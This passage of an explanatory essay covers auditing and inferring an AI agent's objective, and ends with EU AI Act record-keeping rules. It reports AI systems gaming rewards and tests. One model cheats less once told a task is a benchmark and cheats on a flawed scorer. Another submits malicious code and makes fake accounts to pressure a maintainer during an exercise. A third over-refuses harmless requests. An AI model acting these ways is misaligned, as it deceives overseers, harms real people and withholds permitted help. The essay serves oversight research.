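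The approximation also ignores correlations between weights, so its estimate of uncertainty can shrink even when the data leave the reward ambiguous. Suppose speed and politeness are equal in all 300 stored cases, each score has noise with a standard deviation of 1, and each weight starts with a standard deviation of 10. The cases constrain only the sum of the two weights, so the true standard deviation of each stays at about 7, but the approximation would give about 0.06. A narrower distribution from this approximation is therefore not enough to show that the objective has become identifiable.

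The retraining experiment is better evidence that more data helped. When Bou and colleagues trained a model with the reward from the first round, it avoided toxic words by producing broken fragments. Training with the rewards from later rounds produced coherent answers that were about as nontoxic as those of a model trained with the true reward.

### Which examples are most informative

Patel and colleagues find that near-ties and misclassified pairs are the most informative, which fits the earlier point that a comparison with an obvious winner carries little information. On 10,000 human-labelled comments, their method was right and the standard one wrong in 1,001 cases, and the reverse was true in 457.

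However, the version that found difficult pairs without labels recovered the size of the reward less accurately than the corresponding standard method, contrary to the paper's text. Its error was 0.82, compared with 0.71 for the standard method, on a measure that ignores differences in scale and offset. A version that used true toxicity labels had an error of 0.63.

The way the method treats close calls may explain this. It requires a larger gap in reward between the two answers in a difficult pair. Patel and colleagues prove that this leaves fewer candidate rewards, but it can also exclude the true reward if the answers really are almost equally good. They acknowledge that their method may mistake real ambiguity for error. Difficult cases are the best ones for an operator to send to reviewers, who should be able to answer that two options are nearly equal.

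In Bou and colleagues' framework, cases where the plausible rewards disagree most need attention. They inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and tested whether uncertainty about the reward could identify the resulting answers. Uncertainty ranked an altered example above an unaltered one 86% to 88% of the time, compared with 55% to 58% for a toxicity score. They also report a correlation of 0.989 between uncertainty and distance from the training data, but this is largely expected because uncertainty in a linear model grows with the size of the features almost by construction.

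Beigi and colleagues treat answers that score highly but show bad behaviour as the key examples. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each internal state with a few active features, to split the reward into a sum of feature contributions. They consider a feature suspect if its average contribution on known bad answers is at least two standard deviations above normal. In a model biased towards long answers, this test identified 22 features, including ones for padding, repetition and unnecessary caveats.

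In tests, penalising the suspect features in a different, overcautious model cut its refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, without reducing its refusals of harmful ones. The method needs about 100 to 500 labelled bad answers, so it is poorly suited to finding a kind of misconduct that nobody has yet seen. But it gives an operator a good reason to archive corrected failures, such as tickets that earned high ratings for unrequested refunds.

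### A reward model separate from the agent

An operator could avoid some of this reconstruction by keeping the intended objective in a separate model. Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose learning a reward model from examples of expert behavior, without training an agent at the same time. People could inspect and edit the reward model, and several agents could use it.

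In this design, automated attackers search the reward model for mistakes, and a person reviews the most important ones. Every proposed repair must withstand new attacks and pass regression tests, which check that known good behaviour still scores well. A person must then approve the repair before it takes effect. With version control, developers could tell whether a failure came from the stated reward or from an agent that hadn't learned to follow it.

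A dated change to the reward model would record a change of policy, which would help the marketplace distinguish it from drift. But the reward model wouldn't show what the agent was pursuing, so the operator would still have to compare the agent's choices with the reward model's scores. Malomgré and Simoens report no experiments with language models.

If the reward model learns only to favor conduct that resembles expert data, it could give a low score to an unusual but correct action. After training on thousands of shipping tickets, for example, it might treat stopping to check an identity as a mistake. The proposed method can learn from negative examples, so the marketplace should include tickets where an agent wrongly skipped the check.

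### When a good fit is misleading

An inferred reward can fit an agent's behaviour without being an objective that the agent holds. Beigi and colleagues' formula yields a reward for any two models that give every answer some probability, so even a random change to the weights would have a reward that "explains" it.

The best reply is to test the inferred reward's predictions. A reward that uses few features and correctly predicts choices in new situations is more useful than one that only fits old answers, whether or not the agent represents it internally. An operator could infer a reward from half of the audit cases and check whether it predicts the agent's choices in the other half, including cases where speed and safety conflict in unfamiliar ways. Accurate predictions would still leave the structural ambiguity described earlier. Looking inside the model doesn't easily resolve that ambiguity,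 since the refusal direction changed by almost the same amount in the safest and least safe versions of Mistral.

The features may also omit what matters, like the frozen features that couldn't distinguish a forged document from a genuine one. The three papers mostly test toxicity, helpfulness and known reward models, for which suitable features exist. Repeated errors on similar cases can reveal a missing feature, but only if the audit set includes cases where that feature varies. Reviewers should therefore record the reasons for their decisions and check whether the fitted reward can represent those reasons.

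### Models that recognise tests

Audit results are also less informative if an agent behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. In tests covered by *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour because of it, a distinction cheema (2026) draws in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Anthropic's audit linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, but cheema argues that the company gave little information about how those choices changed.

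In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) measured such a change in a small experiment that gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Adding a line that identified the task as part of a behaviour benchmark reduced cheating from 34% to 7% of runs. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the findings tentative, and they come from one altered prompt. Fable 5.2 rarely cheated in most other environments designed to tempt it, but it cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring system.

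The information matrix is missing a feature for whether the agent recognizes a test, and that feature has the same value in every audit case. If an agent gives safety extra weight when it suspects a test, more audit cases won't separate that extra weight from the weight it ordinarily gives safety, but live work could.

Reviewers can compare audit results with a sample of real decisions on similar requests. If an agent fails none of 300 audit cases but 6 of 300 live ones, the chance that all six failures would fall in the live sample is 1.6% if the true failure rates are equal. The operator can also build audit cases from real tickets and run them with the usual tools, using simulated accounts so that no money moves. Another useful check is to tell the agent explicitly that the case is a test, as peralice did. But if its behaviour stays the same, the agent may have suspected a test both times.

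Suspecting a simulation doesn't excuse bad behaviour either. In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with internet access and some safeguards turned off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it.

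Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating misconduct as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model believes it is in a simulation. This is sensible for deployed agents too, since they can do real damage if they mistake a real customer for part of a test.

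Good behaviour is harder to interpret. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better in this kind of test because their training had improved or because they recognised the test. Records of live work could help settle such disputes if the operator keeps them.

### Record-keeping under the EU AI Act

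The European Union's AI Act (2024) requires some of these records for high-risk systems, including many used in hiring or credit scoring. An agent that only answers sellers' questions probably wouldn't count as high-risk, but its operator could still keep the same records.

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The provider and the organisation using the system must each keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years. Six months is short for rare cases, because a ticket from March could be gone by October. The logs also needn't include reviewers' judgements, so complying with the Act doesn't ensure that the records are enough to determine the objective.

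The Act requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to address any such feedback loops. An unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose counts as a "substantial modification" and requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. Changes that the provider planned and documented at the initial assessment don't count. A provider therefore has reason to specify in advance what its system may learn, which tests each update must pass and when to restore an earlier version.

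The 2024 text set most of these duties to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for systems classed as high-risk by their use, and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Operators can check the current consolidated text for the date that applies to their system.
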